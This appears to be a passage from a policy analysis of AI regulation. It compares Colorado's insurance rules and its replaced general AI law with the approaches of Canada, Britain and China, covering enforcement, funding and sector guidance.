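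More than three years later, the Division has not adopted the draft. A bulletin it issued in October 2024 and reissued on 10 June 2026 excuses insurers from describing their quantitative testing in annual reports until the Division adopts testing rules, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. The rest of the regulation still applies. The bulletin has suspended part of a binding regulation, although the Division describes its bulletins as interpretations that create no binding norms.

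No public record of an examination finding or a penalty under the regulation appears to exist. Outsiders can infer little from this, because the statute keeps insurers' documents confidential. The Division may have corrected insurers privately or only received their reports. It could publish how many insurers filed corrective plans without identifying any of them.

### The general law that Colorado replaced

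Colorado's legislators based their 2024 general AI law on the EU's AI Act, not on the state's insurance statute, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The 2024 law required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination, assess the impact of their high-risk systems and tell people about automated decisions. It never took effect. After a federal lawsuit challenged it, Attorney General Phillip Weiser said his office would not enforce the law while its replacement was pending, Lowenstein Sandler reports.

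Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. The two laws treat the sectors differently.

| Sector | 2024 law, never in effect | 2026 law, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | Compliant if subject to the 2021 insurance statute | The same for insurance, but covered when they hire staff |
| Banks | Exempt if a bank regulator examined them under AI guidance at least as strict as the law | Covered, though a federal credit-denial notice can count if it contains the required information |
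| Employers | Risk management programme, impact assessments and notices | Notices, explanations and human review |

The old exemption for banks shows how a general law can depend on a sector rule that the legislature does not control. To qualify, a bank would have had to point to published guidance that imposed requirements on its AI. After 17 April 2026, federal regulators' main guidance on models expressly set no enforceable standards and left out generative AI. If the 2024 law had taken effect in June with that exemption, banks would have had a much weaker claim to it. The legislature removed the exemption less than a month after the federal change, but the committee that recommended the new law was responding to wider complaints about overregulation and ambiguity.

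Colorado's new AI law imposes narrower duties than the 2024 law it replaced (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026), but Goodwin shows that it reaches further in other respects. It adds banks and credit unions, and it covers systems that are more than a trivial factor in a decision, where the 2024 law required a "substantial factor". Developers and the companies that use their systems also cannot contract out of their own liability for discrimination. Goodwin expects this to push both to test their systems even though the law no longer requires it.

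That expectation is plausible for a large lender with lawyers who follow discrimination cases, but less so for a small employer, who may never face a claim because rejected applicants seldom learn enough to bring one. The law's notices should help by telling people that software played a part and how to request a human review.

Colorado's rules for employers and insurers have so far become less alike, although the sector-first view predicted that the employer rules would borrow from the insurer rules. The 2024 law included a risk management programme similar to the one insurers must have, but the legislature dropped the programme. Some borrowing has gone the other way, since the 2026 act lets the insurance commissioner write new rules on what insurers must tell consumers.

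### Where Colorado's law stands now

The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine warned that a lawsuit by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay it. The date had not changed as of 20 November, when Zweifel-Keegan's *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules* (2026) described the coming obligations.

The attorney general's office, which must finish its rules on explanations and human review by the same date, published a revised draft on 6 October and heard comments on 26 October. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, reports that the office offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", and objects that this promise does not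 bind the office later. Banking and technology groups also argued that the draft might conflict with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

For the statute's first three years, until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, unless a correction is impossible or the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Individuals cannot sue under the statute.

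The legislature also gave the office only $46,190 for the budget year to June 2027, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra full-time post. The law applies to schools, landlords, lenders, employers and many others, so a person working two days a week is unlikely to inspect them unless someone complains. The law starts halfway through that budget year, and later budgets could be larger.

The act will provide useful evidence, because each January from 2028 the attorney general must report how many actions the office filed, how many correction periods it offered and how many companies missed them. But the reporting duty is in the same part of the act as the correction period, which expires on 1 January 2030. Unless lawmakers extend it, Colorado will publish only two reports, in 2028 and 2029.

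### Canada, where the sector rule outlived the bill

Canada's experience shows that sector rules can grow without a general law behind them. The government introduced its AI and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. The act left ministers to define later which "high-impact" systems it covered, and it made the industry minister and an official in the minister's own department responsible for enforcement. Critics objected to both. The bill was still in committee when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, and it lapsed.

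Eight months later the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, which supervises Canada's banks, published a much broader version of its Guideline E-23 on model risk. The 2017 version covered banks and other deposit-taking institutions. The new one will also apply to insurers from 1 May 2027, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning.

Canadian and American regulators both replaced older guidance within about seven months, moving in opposite directions. Because guidance is not binding, the American agencies could loosen theirs easily, though that does not explain why they wanted to. Canada's regulator used the same freedom to ask for more. A binding rule would have been harder for the American agencies to loosen, but it might also have slowed Canada's expansion.

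The wider guideline does not help Canadians outside finance. Employers in other sectors still have no general AI statute to follow, and the bank regulator cannot enact one.

### Britain and China without a general law

Britain's 2023 white paper described a legal duty on regulators to consider its five AI principles as the next step, but Britain has not created that duty. In July 2024 the newly elected Labour government promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a bill. The Prudential Regulation Authority's principles on bank models took effect on schedule in May 2024, so Britain, like Canada, has finalized sector rules but no general AI law.

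China has come closer to passing a general law. The National People's Congress, its legislature, included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft had appeared by mid-2026, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. The plans may not mean a vote is near. In March 2026 the head of the legislature's standing committee said it would step up research on AI-related legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026). MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) reports that a legislative official's article in April 2026 pointed to a tailored approach.

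Sheehan had thought a draft might come in late 2023 or 2024, so the forecast was at least eighteen months too early. Scholars led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have written a model law that proposes a dedicated AI regulator and licences for high-risk activities, but it has no legal effect.

Chinese agencies kept issuing narrow rules in the meantime, an approach officials call "small-incision". Rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, and rules requiring AI companions to guard against emotional dependency followed in July 2026. The agencies have also kept enforcing their rules. In April 2026 the CAC began a new campaign against services that had skipped the required filing or left content unlabelled, and in June it opened a public channel for complaints.

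Some of China's newer measures partly serve the purpose of a general law. Since March 2026, organisations across industries have had to put AI projects through an ethics review, usually by their own committee, with outside experts checking certain riskier projects, such as highly autonomous systems where safety is critical. The 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law also added an article on AI, which requires the state to support innovation while strengthening ethics and safety supervision. The article sets no detailed duties for companies but gives ministries a statutory basis for further rules. Sheehan had cited the Cybersecurity Law as the model for turning narrow measures into a broad statute. China has so far amended that law to mention AI and kept adding narrow rules beneath it, so its ministries have less need for a separate AI law than Sheehan expected.
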